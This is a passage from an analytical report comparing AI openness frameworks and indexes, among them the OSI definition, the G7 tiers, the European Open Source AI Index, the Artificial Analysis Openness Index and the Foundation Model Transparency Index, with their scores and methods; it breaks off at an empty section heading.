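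The Open Source Initiative (OSI) compares its definition to a bar laid across the framework's three classes, but the definition's requirements do not follow the order of the classes. The OSI's checklist, which it describes as a learning tool, requires preprocessing code, which the framework does not require until Class I. It makes the model card and evaluation results optional, although Class III requires both. A Class II model can therefore fail the definition if its developer withholds the preprocessing code, and a model that satisfies the definition can get no class because it lacks a model card.

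#### The dispute over training data

Critics argue that a language model cannot be truly open source unless its training data is fully public. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their concerns that without all the data, outsiders cannot fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer. The comparison with software seems to support them, since a program is open source only if people can get its source code, and a model's behaviour comes largely from its data.

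The OSI replies that training data is not source code. It considers source code to be the form of a program that people would use to change it, and people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition thought the code for training and data processing was more important than the data for modifying a model.

The OSI's other main reply is that laws that let a developer train on a text often restrict sharing it. Privacy law protects medical records, some Indigenous knowledge has its own protections, and a book in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. In the OSI's view, a rule requiring developers to share all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while closed competitors trained on everything else. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* also describes this disadvantage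 against opaque, proprietary projects. The OSI also points out that developers can remove the unshareable data and retrain on the rest, and that other organisations are free to set stricter standards.

The argument about source code is convincing when the goal is to modify a model, but less so when the goal is to study it. A company can fine-tune a model without ever seeing the original data. A researcher who suspects that test questions leaked into the training text needs to search that text, and a description of it is rarely enough. The OSI accepts that training data is important for studying models. The legal argument is strongest for patient records. It is weaker for web pages, because a developer can often publish their addresses even when it may not republish their contents, and the OSI's rule for public data requires this. But since the OSI does not review systems, the developer decides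 which data counts as unshareable.

Another objection is to the single threshold. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the OSI should have helped to define a spectrum instead of applying one rule to everything. A clear threshold, however, is harder for marketing departments to blur. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), Open Future sees the definition's main value in its clear stance on what is not open source, though it considers the data-sharing requirements unsettled. The threshold also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain disclosure duties. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, called version 1.0 a starting point and recalled "the occasional heated exchange" during its development, according to BigDATAwire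 (2024).

### The G7's four labels

Governments moved towards a spectrum in 2026. On 29 May, in Paris, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 countries agreed on a common vocabulary, after what the Open Source Initiative describes as a three-month partnership with it. The G7's *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) is not binding. It defines four tiers, from most to least open, all for AI that developers release free of charge:

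| Tier | What the developer releases | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | weights, deployment code, training code and full training data | open source |
| Open Source AI | the same, but with detailed information in place of any data that it cannot share | open source |
| Open Weights AI | weights and deployment code | open source |
| Weights Available AI | weights and deployment code | restricts some uses, such as commercial ones |

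Deployment code is the code needed to run the model. Training code includes the programs that processed and filtered the data, so a developer must disclose its filtering methods to reach the upper two tiers.

The top tier describes what the OSI's critics want, while the second is close to the OSI's definition but stricter about missing data. The ministers allow a developer to withhold data only where sharing is "legally or technically impossible". The OSI's definition is also meant to let developers withhold data that they could perhaps share but whose legal status is uncertain, for instance because fair-use rules differ between countries. A developer that withholds such data on legal advice might therefore meet the OSI's definition but not the G7's.

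When training data is missing, the G7 expects a complete description of all of it, with lists of what is publicly available or obtainable from third parties. It is unclear whether this is a requirement or a recommendation, because the glossary in the text published by the University of Toronto's G7 Information Centre says the information "must should include" these items. The drafters may have left both options in.

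The ministers also recommend that anyone who calls an AI "open" at least state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. That would make openwashing harder even for developers who ignore the four labels. But none of the tiers requires a model card or test results, so a developer can earn the Open Weights label without publishing any account of how it trained or tested the model.

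The following table applies the four schemes to five hypothetical releases:

| Release | Solaiman's level | Model Openness Framework | OSI definition | G7 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed model sold through an API, with a long system card | API | none | fails | none |
| weights and deployment code under a licence that bars some commercial uses | downloadable | none | fails | Weights Available AI |
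| weights, deployment code and the Class III documents, all under open licences | downloadable | Class III | fails | Open Weights AI |
| the same, plus all other code, the evaluation data and a full description of patient records that the developer may not share | downloadable | Class II | passes | Open Source AI |
| every component, with openly licensed datasets | fully open | Class I | passes | Open Source AI with Open Data |

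The schemes agree on the order because each release in the table offers at least as much as the one above it, apart from the system card. They agree less well on mixed releases. If a university published its complete training data and code but barred commercial use of the weights, the release would get the G7's lowest label and no class under the framework. Researchers might still learn more from it than from the Class III model in the table.

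### AI systems as digital public goods

These thresholds matter to the United Nations because it promotes digital public goods, which are open software, data, content and AI systems that governments can adopt and adapt, especially in developing countries. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which the UN supports, keeps a registry of them. To be listed, a product must meet nine requirements, including an open licence, good documentation, compliance with privacy law, relevance to the UN's development goals and a design that avoids harm.

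The registry held 241 verified products at the beginning of 2026. But as of 2025, the Alliance had not identified any AI system that fully met its standard, according to an assessment by Stinckwich and colleagues at the United Nations University for the Asian Development Bank. A few submissions were close, but two questions were still unanswered, one about the openness of training data and the other about evidence that a system does no harm.

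The Alliance had already revised its AI standard in 2025, after recommendations from an expert group it convened with UNICEF. The group favoured the OSI's pass-or-fail definition for models. It asked developers to release as much data as possible and to offer samples, synthetic data or controlled access where they could not release everything. The group rejected licences that ban harmful uses, because they are hard to enforce and conflict with the OSI's definition. Instead, it wanted developers to supply risk assessments, test results and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training.

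Stinckwich and colleagues suspect that strict openness requirements are one reason the category is empty. Many systems built for the public good use health records or community data that nobody should publish, and small teams may lack the staff to write all the documents. This is plausible, but the absence of approved systems does not prove it, since the submissions also lacked settled evidence on harm, which a looser rule on data would not have provided.

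Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On a five-point scale, respondents gave free access without third-party interference the highest average rating of any attribute (4.70) and being free of charge the lowest (4.03). Respondents from countries less prepared for AI cared more about cost. People who rated open source highly also tended to rate public benefit lower, which the team interpreted as a tension between maximum openness and safe, beneficial results. With 37 respondents, that pattern is only suggestive. A more concrete point from the interviews is that a government without computing power or trained staff gains little from the right to download a model.

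The assessment recommends the Model Openness Framework as a shared way to describe how open an AI system is, but not as a final test of whether it is open. This is sensible, since a ministry learns more from a list of components than from a pass or a fail. The classes would still suit poorly the systems that most concern Stinckwich and colleagues. A medical model trained on private records could not rise above Class II, even if its developer gave approved researchers controlled access to those records, because Class I requires releasing the datasets themselves. Stinckwich and colleagues also want independent checks on developers' claims, which the framework does not include.

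## Openness indexes that score each part of a model, from 2023

Andreas Liesenfeld, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands wanted to compare releases that were open in some parts and closed in others. They graded each part separately and later added up the grades, instead of sorting each release into a class. A model without a model card loses only one point in the Radboud index, but it doesn't qualify for any class of the Model Openness Framework. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published another index of this kind in December 2025.

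### "Opening up ChatGPT"

Three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew API access to its Codex model with three days' notice, which made at least 100 research papers harder to reproduce. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) gave this as one reason scientists should not rely on closed models, and surveyed 15 open alternatives. They excluded models as closed as ChatGPT, such as Google's Bard, and products that only relayed messages to ChatGPT.

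The team graded each project as open, partly open or closed on 13 features. These covered what the developer had released, how well it had documented the system and how outsiders could get access. All 15 projects were more open than ChatGPT. The top two were BigScience's BLOOMZ and mT0, which the team counted as one project, and Open Assistant, which had collected its fine-tuning data from volunteers.

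Many of the other projects had gaps that came from the base models they used. A small team would typically fine-tune a model whose developer had not documented its training data, so the team could not describe that data even if it published all of its own work. At most half of the projects shared the human feedback they had used in post-training, and none had a peer-reviewed paper.

Some models also inherited legal problems. The makers of Baize, a dataset of ChatGPT's conversations with itself, allowed only research use. According to Liesenfeld and colleagues, the Falcon models incorporated Baize, but their developer advertised them for commercial use.

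### Fourteen features and a score

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, extended the survey to 40 text generators and six image generators, and added model cards as a fourteenth feature. They also scored each model out of 14, giving one point for each open grade, half a point for each partial grade and none for a closed grade. The definitions below are from the index's later database description, which Ecosyste.ms' *main-database* reproduces.

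| Feature | Open (1 point) | Partial (½ point) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model data | all data sources shared or open for inspection | some of them |
| End model data | all data sources shared or open for inspection | some of them |
| Base model weights | shared | partly shared |
| End model weights | shared | partly shared |
| Training code | all code for data processing, training and tuning | some of it |
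| Code documentation | covers every component | covers some components |
| Hardware architecture | full account of the hardware and training setup | partial account |
| Preprint | covers all major parts of the system | covers some parts |
| Peer-reviewed paper | covers all parts of the system | covers some parts |
| Model card | comprehensive | partial |
| Datasheet | comprehensive, following Gebru and colleagues | partial |
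| Package | versioned release in a software repository | code or a web interface only |
| API | unrestricted access | commercial or restricted access |
| Licence | OSI-approved licences for everything, including data and code | OSI-approved licence for some parts, such as weights |

The end model is the one that people actually use, after post-training.

To demonstrate the method, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared two models that their developers called open source, BLOOMZ and Llama 2. For BLOOMZ, BigScience released its training code, described its pre-training data in detail and named the collection of prompts it used for fine-tuning. It also published peer-reviewed papers, including one on the model's carbon footprint. Meta released scripts for running Llama 2 but no training code, and required people to request access to the weights. It withheld the more than one million human comparisons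 it used in fine-tuning and, as its model card showed, disclosed almost nothing about the pre-training data.

OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat (from the LLM360 research project) ranked highest among text generators. For roughly the bottom third, developers had released little besides the weights. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accused many such developers of openwashing, and expected the exemptions for open models in the EU's AI Act to encourage it.

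Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also showed that a simpler measure could easily hide these differences. Almost half of the text generators would count as open if judged only by whether their weights were available, but only a handful would if judged by their fine-tuning data. An assessor could instead divide the total score into bands, like the EU's energy labels for appliances, or set a single pass mark, but either step discards information. They predicted that companies would lobby for whichever features were easiest to satisfy.

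They weighted all features equally for simplicity, and suggested that people who care most about training data give it more weight. Equal weights favour well-documented models, because a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the entire pre-training dataset. The six features from code documentation to datasheets make up 43% of the points, while the two kinds of data make up 14%.

### The European Open Source AI Index

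In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) relaunched the survey as the European Open Source AI Index, a searchable website that also covers code, video and audio models. They compared openness to press freedom, which organisations also measure by combining several kinds of evidence. A small team of academics and volunteers maintains the index at Radboud University, according to its website.

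The European Open Source AI Index covers models that their developers describe or market as open. It normally has one entry for each model family, based on the largest model in the latest version. Anyone can propose an entry through GitHub, but its *Contribution Guidelines* require links to sources for the grades. The maintainers can ask for changes before they accept an entry. The *OLMo* entry, for example, links to the datasets from all three steps of the base model's training.

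Public evidence also lets readers find mistakes. In January 2026, the European Open Source AI Index still supported several of its judgements on Mistral Large 3 with links to documents about Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023. The maintainers had rewritten the entry by April, but the index's *Mistral Large 3* page then linked to the model card of MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model. A small team maintaining more than a hundred entries will probably miss some such errors, so it is worth opening the links before choosing a model.

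The April entry also shows how few points a weights-only release gets. It scored the model on 12 features, because the maintainers had dropped the package and the API. Mistral got two points for releasing the base and end weights. Its open-source licence covered only the weights, which gets half a point under the definitions above, and a model card mainly about running the model could add another half. The entry reported no training data, training code, hardware details, preprint, paper or datasheet. With the 2024 weighting, the total is at most 3 points out of 12. In a commentary on the model's launch, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of openwashing and pointed to Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, as a European model with much more open data.

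Dropping the package and the API removed two features that had more to do with convenience than disclosure, and raised documentation's share of the points from 43% to 50%.

The August 2026 update of the European Open Source AI Index ranks more than 120 language and speech models. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ, OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 are around the middle, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 are lower, and Alibaba's Qwen, Cohere's Command A and xAI's Grok 2 are near the bottom. Exact positions mean little. Mistral Large 3, for instance, is one of 12 consecutive models listed in reverse alphabetical order, from XVERSE to BitNet, which suggests that all 12 have the same score.

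BLOOMZ ranks third even though it can no longer earn the full point for its licence. Its weights are released under a responsible AI licence, which prohibits certain harmful uses. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave such licences full marks in 2024, but the later definition gives full marks only to OSI-approved licences. Under the Model Openness Framework, BLOOMZ would not qualify for any class with this licence.

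Lumo, a chatbot from the European privacy company Proton, ranks last. Proton described Lumo's code as fully open source, but Dingemanse (2025) found public code only for its web and mobile apps. Proton replied that Lumo used several open models, including OLMo 2, and was not itself a model. Dingemanse left the assessment unchanged because Proton had not published the system prompt or the method for choosing which model answers each message. He argued that Lumo could be at most as open as the least open model it used. This rule is reasonable for a product like Lumo because users can't tell which model is answering them.

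Lumo is in the index only because Proton called it open. Anthropic does not market Claude as open, so Claude has no entry and avoids a low rank. Leaving out such models makes sense in an index meant to check claims of openness, but it leaves users of closed models with no scores to compare.

### What counts as open data

Training data is the hardest feature to grade. In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admitted that they were "only scraping the surface", because even the most open developers often described their data without sharing it or gave few details of how they had processed it. In July 2026, Blankvoort explained in *Assessing data transparency* how the European index now handles the problem.

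Assessors grade pre-training data and fine-tuning data separately, because developers often publish the second but not the first. They also consider the whole chain of fine-tuning. If one company fine-tunes another's chatbot, publishing its own examples is not enough, because the earlier company's examples also shaped the model. This requirement addresses the inherited gaps that the team found in 2023.

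The rule on depth is much more lenient. Blankvoort distinguishes four kinds of disclosure, each useful for a different purpose, and the index accepts any one of them as satisfactory:

| What the developer discloses | Main use |
|---|---|
| list of data sources | checking whether the developer had the rights to use the data |
| exact mixture of data | theoretical evaluation of the model |
| filtering method | replicating the model |
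| full dataset | open-source development |

If one developer publishes its full dataset and another publishes only its filtering method, both satisfy the index. A novelist could search the dataset for her books, but she would learn almost nothing from the filtering method. A list of sources might show her that the developer used a collection of pirated books, but a researcher could not retrain the model without knowing how much of each source went in. Blankvoort accepts that a model with data rated "open" in the index may lack details that a particular person needs, and advises people to check for themselves.

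Few developers disclose all four kinds, so requiring all four would give nearly every model the same low grade. The lenient rule also gives credit to developers that can describe their data but are not allowed to share it. But the index already has a partial grade, which could have gone to developers that disclose only one kind. Under the lenient rule, someone who filters the index for models with open base data will find models that offer very different amounts of information.

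Even releasing a full dataset may not settle questions about rights. Blankvoort points out that many openly licensed datasets contain copyrighted material, so besides checking the licence, assessors have to ask where the text came from.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis gives different scores to some of the kinds of data disclosure that the European index treats alike. It also includes closed models. Its index has two parts, availability and transparency. Availability covers whether people can get the model and use it freely. Transparency covers whether they could recreate it or reuse its data and methods. The specification from Artificial Analysis sets out six components, each worth up to three points:

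| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | closed, no API | closed, API hides some output | closed, API shows all output | open weights |
| Weights: licence | closed, or no commercial use | commercial use with attribution | commercial use without attribution | no meaningful limits |
| Data: access | little or no disclosure | some details of sources and categories | full account of the data mix, substantial data shared | all data shared |
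| Data: licence | no commercial use, or no substantial data | commercial use with attribution | commercial use without attribution | no meaningful limits |
| Method: disclosure | little or none | architecture | some further technical details | all key technical details |
| Method: code | none | names of openly available frameworks | full training code or guide | the same, with commercial use allowed |

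The first two components make up availability, worth up to 6 points, and the other four make up transparency, worth up to 12. Assessors score each of the two data components separately for pre-training and post-training, then average the two scores. Pre-training data counts as "substantial" if it has more than a trillion tokens, and post-training data does if there is enough for others to reuse in training.

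The final score is 100 × (*W* + *D* + *M*) / 18, where *W*, *D* and *M* are the points for weights, data and method, each out of 6. The following table applies this formula to four models. The figures for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in December 2026, except for their method scores, which are calculated from the totals. Those for Nemotron Nano 9B v2 are from the launch of the index a year earlier.

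| Component | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weights: licence | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Data: access | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Data: licence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Method: disclosure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Method: code | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Score out of 100 | 89 | 83 | 67 | 6 |

Olmo 3 and Apertus are among fourteen models from three developers that share the top score of 89. No model has a perfect score, and none had one when the index launched. Olmo 3 loses two points only because its data licence requires attribution. Anyone can already read the data, so removing that requirement would raise its score to 100 without making any new information public.

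The two Nemotron models show the same effect. Nvidia's newer model scores 16 points more out of 100 than the older one, entirely because it has a freer licence for the weights and better access to the training code; their data scores are identical. Licences account for half of the index's 18 points if the code component is counted as a licence component, as it is in the index's own rubric. Only two of the six components, data access and method disclosure, are mainly about information. On those two, Olmo 3 scores 6 points out of 6, both Nemotron models score 5 and o3 scores none.

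The average also limits the score of a model fine-tuned from another developer's model. Suppose a university publishes all its fine-tuning data under a licence that requires attribution, but the base model's developer disclosed nothing. The university's model scores 3 for access to post-training data and 0 for pre-training data, an average of 1.5. Its licence scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5, so it gets 2 out of 6 points for data, half as many as Olmo 3. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* also requires developers to make new disclosures for each release, or at least to state which parts are unchanged, so an old technical report does not automatically count for an updated model.

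#### Why closed models score so low

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest score in December 2026, at 6 out of 100, or one of 18 possible points. A closed model gets 0 for its weights licence and at most 2 for access to its weights, so it can earn at most 2 of the 6 points for availability. OpenAI's models lose one of those two points because their API hides some of what they generate, such as their raw reasoning. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both points because its API showed all its output.

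Closed models can still score more than 1 or 2 points under the rubric. A developer could withhold its weights, data and code but describe its data sources in detail (1 point), publish every key technical detail of its method (3 points) and name the openly available software frameworks it used (1 point). An API that showed all output would bring the total to 7 points, or 39 out of 100. An open-weight model with the most permissive licence but no disclosures would score 6 points, or 33 out of 100.

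Closed models score low partly because of the rubric and partly because their developers disclose little. A developer loses at least four points by keeping the weights closed and another five by not disclosing its data and methods, though it could earn those five by releasing only documents. Under the specification, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 received no points for their methods.

The Artificial Analysis rubric does not cover test results, energy use or what happens after launch. Writer's disclosure of the energy and water used for Palmyra X5 would therefore add no points, though it counted in Writer's favour in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A low score from Artificial Analysis is good evidence that outsiders cannot rebuild a model, but weaker evidence that its developer is secretive about other matters.

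#### Is a higher score better?

Artificial Analysis (2025) states that the index measures openness "without presuming an 'optimal' score" for any situation. The company acknowledges that competition, safety and regulation can be reasons to withhold something, and that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. This is sensible because the index does not measure whether a release would be dangerous.

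The company's charts are less neutral. One plots availability against transparency and labels a "most attractive quadrant", presumably the one where both are high. A ranked list with scores out of 100 also encourages people to treat the top model as the best, regardless of the accompanying text.

Very different models can also get the same total, as in any additive scheme. An open-weight model with the freest licence and no disclosures scores 33, and so does a closed model whose developer offers a full API, describes its data sources in detail and publishes every key technical detail. Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for availability and transparency, which are more useful than the total.

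The European index and the Artificial Analysis index rank the most open releases broadly similarly, with OLMo and Apertus near the top of both. K2-V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is an exception. It shares first place in the Artificial Analysis index but is thirteenth in the European one. The European index also gives points for peer-reviewed papers and datasheets, which Artificial Analysis does not score.

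## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The European index leaves out closed models and Artificial Analysis gives them very low scores, so neither is very useful for comparing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows such comparisons because it scores companies on what they tell the public, whether or not they release their models. A foundation model, such as a large language model or an image generator, is trained on broad data and can serve many purposes. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023. They warned in AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* that transparency was declining while the models' influence grew, and compared this to the opacity of social media.

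### How companies earn points

The 100 indicators fall into three domains. *Upstream* indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and compute. *Model* indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks and release. *Downstream* indicators cover who uses it, what the company forbids and how it deals with problems after launch. The 2025 edition has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. Each indicator earns either zero or one point, for a total score out of 100.

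The researchers judge each company by one flagship model, chosen based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. For the 2025 edition they used flagships as of May that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report for each company, with every answer and the reason for its score. The examples below come from CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *IBM Transparency Report*.

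| Indicator | What earns the point | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" | the size for each type of data, to one significant figure | not disclosed: 0 | 12 trillion tokens: 1 |
| For web crawling, "what is the crawler name and opt-out protocol?" | both pieces of information | GPTBot, which website owners can block: 1 | IBMCrawlerBot, which obeys websites' instructions to crawlers: 1 |
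| Payment for licensed data | how the company pays each of its five largest sources, or a statement that a contract forbids disclosure | not disclosed: 0 | licence fees for three sources, and a contract that forbids disclosure for the fourth: 1 |

Companies earn no points for vague answers. One indicator covers how the company acquired its data. OpenAI answered that it used public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. The scorers gave no point because the exact methods were unclear. IBM earned the point by listing existing public datasets, web crawling, licensing and synthetic data as its methods.

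Companies can also earn points by stating that they do not do something. IBM satisfied five indicators, including one on the treatment of data workers, by stating that it did not train on its customers' prompts and had acquired no new human-generated data. These statements are useful, for example to a bank that wants to know whether IBM trains on the prompts it sends. But a company that hires people to write training examples can satisfy the data-worker indicator only by disclosing their pay, the main countries they work in and their legal protections, or by saying that it doesn't know.

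The scorers were also lenient about versions. IBM's flagship was Granite 3.3, but the training compute in its report is for Granite 3.0.

Two researchers score every indicator independently and discuss any differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, according to Wan and colleagues. Each company then receives its provisional scores and can contest them or supply more information, even if it did not write a report. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points at this stage, almost a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exchange.

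### Three editions with different methods

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | the researchers | the companies | seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | original 100 | the same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest score | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |

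The first edition, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored ten companies on information found by searching the internet. No company did well, but 82 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one company.

For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the indicators but asked companies to write their own reports instead of searching for the information themselves. They made the change because searching was slow, could miss documents or leave scorers guessing what a company meant, and gave companies no chance to disclose anything new. The team contacted 19 developers, and 14 sent reports. The mean score rose by 21 points in about half a year.

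Much of that rise came from the new method. On average, developers disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much compute and which hardware they had used, or that they had used no human labour to create training data. The improvement was real because the public gained this information, but it shows that companies will answer some questions when researchers ask, not that they will publish the answers unprompted.

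The researchers rewrote the indicators for the third edition and made some stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training. It also has to publish the code and prompts for its tests to show that outsiders can repeat them. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies only have to name their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and they can earn some points by explaining that another party, such as a cloud provider, holds the information. The new indicators cover topics such as synthetic data, whistleblower protection and the prevention of model theft.

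In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted sent reports (30%), down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it was not an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is odd, because the three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses.

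The researchers wrote reports for six important companies that had not sent their own: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They also had an AI agent based on Claude 4 search the same companies' websites and documents. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the humans had found on eight. It was better at finding scattered facts about policies and products than at reading long technical reports, and it also returned irrelevant material, so people checked its findings and decided all the scores.

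The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website in July 2026, though some articles imply that there is a 2026 edition. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), for example, reports a fall from 58 points "last year" to 40 in 2026, but those are the 2024 and 2025 results. The confusion is understandable because Stanford's separate AI Index report for 2026 cites the figures, and Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal that year.

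### Why the average fell in 2025

The mean score fell from 58 to 40.69. Something other than a decline in transparency explains most of the fall, although the team titled its summary *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

About two thirds of the 17-point fall in the mean score from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in which companies the team scored. For the nine companies in both editions, the mean fell by about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

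Another part of the drop comes from a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own in both years fell by only two points on average, from 56 to 54, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset the other five companies' losses.

Even these smaller differences are hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators are new, so a company could publish the same kinds of information as before and get a different score. The nine unchanged indicators would give the fairest comparison. Wan and colleagues discuss how companies' answers to them changed but don't give an average score.

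The best evidence of a decline is information that companies used to disclose and now withhold:

| Company | Information | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | not disclosed |
| OpenAI | compute provider | Microsoft Azure | not disclosed |
| Meta | training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
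| Mistral | weights | open (Mistral 7B) | closed (Medium 3) |

A stricter test can't explain these cases. The rule for data size had barely changed. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company earned the point by disclosing "2.5 trillion tokens" under the same requirement of one significant figure. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had written one for Llama 2. OpenAI had explained in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4, but disclosed much less about enforcement for o3.

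Several well-known companies became more secretive, Meta and Mistral most of all. But the trend was less widespread across the industry than the 17-point fall suggests, and IBM and Writer became more transparent.

### The three groups of 2025

Wan and colleagues divide the 13 companies into three groups, with mean scores of 78, 36 and 15, though the index has no official tiers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports behind the scores.

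| Group | Company and 2025 model | Weights | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Granite 3.3 | open | – | 64 | 95 |
| | Writer, Palmyra X5 | closed | – | 56 | 72 |
| | AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | open | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Claude 4 | closed | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| | Google, Gemini 2.5 | closed | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| | Amazon, Nova Premier | closed | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| | OpenAI, o3 | closed | 48 | 49 | 35 |
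| | DeepSeek, R1 | open | – | – | 32 |
| | Meta, Llama 4 | open | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| | Alibaba, Qwen 3 | open | – | – | 26 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Medium 3 | closed | – | 55 | 18 |
| | Midjourney, V7 | closed | – | – | 14 |
| | xAI, Grok 3 | closed | – | – | 14 |

The boundaries between these groups come from gaps between the scores. The 20-point gap between AI21 Labs and Anthropic clearly separates the top group, but the gap between Alibaba and Mistral is only eight points, and a single company with a score of 22 would blur it. A developer can know in advance which components it has to release for a class of the Model Openness Framework, but not how much it has to disclose to reach the top group in the next edition of the index, because that will depend on what other companies disclose.

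The companies' rankings are not very stable. Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta fell from first to last by 2025, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first.

### What companies disclose least

Companies disclose the least about what goes into their models. On average, they satisfied 9.2 of the 34 upstream indicators, compared with 13.8 of the 30 model indicators and 17.8 of the 36 downstream indicators. Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none of the upstream indicators, while IBM satisfied all 34.

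| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Compute | 26% |
| Impact | 29% |
| Data acquisition | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | 75% |

Eight companies earned no points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned none for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Of the topics that concern models after launch, companies disclosed the least about how people use them. No company published detailed figures on the amount of use, though Anthropic released an analysis of a million conversations with Claude.

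Every company publishes its terms of use, a log of changes and a list of prohibited uses. These documents also protect the company, for instance by setting out who is liable when something goes wrong. Nearly every company also published results on what its model can do, which help to sell the model, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could expose companies to lawsuits.

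Companies gave reasons for withholding some information. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that details of training data could help attackers poison the data, and that compute figures, combined with other facts, could help competitors or criminals reverse-engineer a model. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data.

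Wan and colleagues also argue that such pressures cannot be the whole explanation, because companies in the same market behave so differently. For every large group of upstream indicators, at least one company scored zero and another at least 90%. This variation doesn't show that disclosure would harm OpenAI as little as it harms IBM. IBM's Granite is a small model, and customers buy it partly because they trust how IBM made it. Wan and colleagues also point out that companies are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. Google's security argument might apply to a combination of compute and architecture, but hardly to the amount of water used in training.

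### Which companies disclose more

#### Open and closed models

The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the entire advantage. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, all scored below the average for the closed group. The median score was lower for the open group, at 32, than for the closed group, at 37.

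#### Business customers

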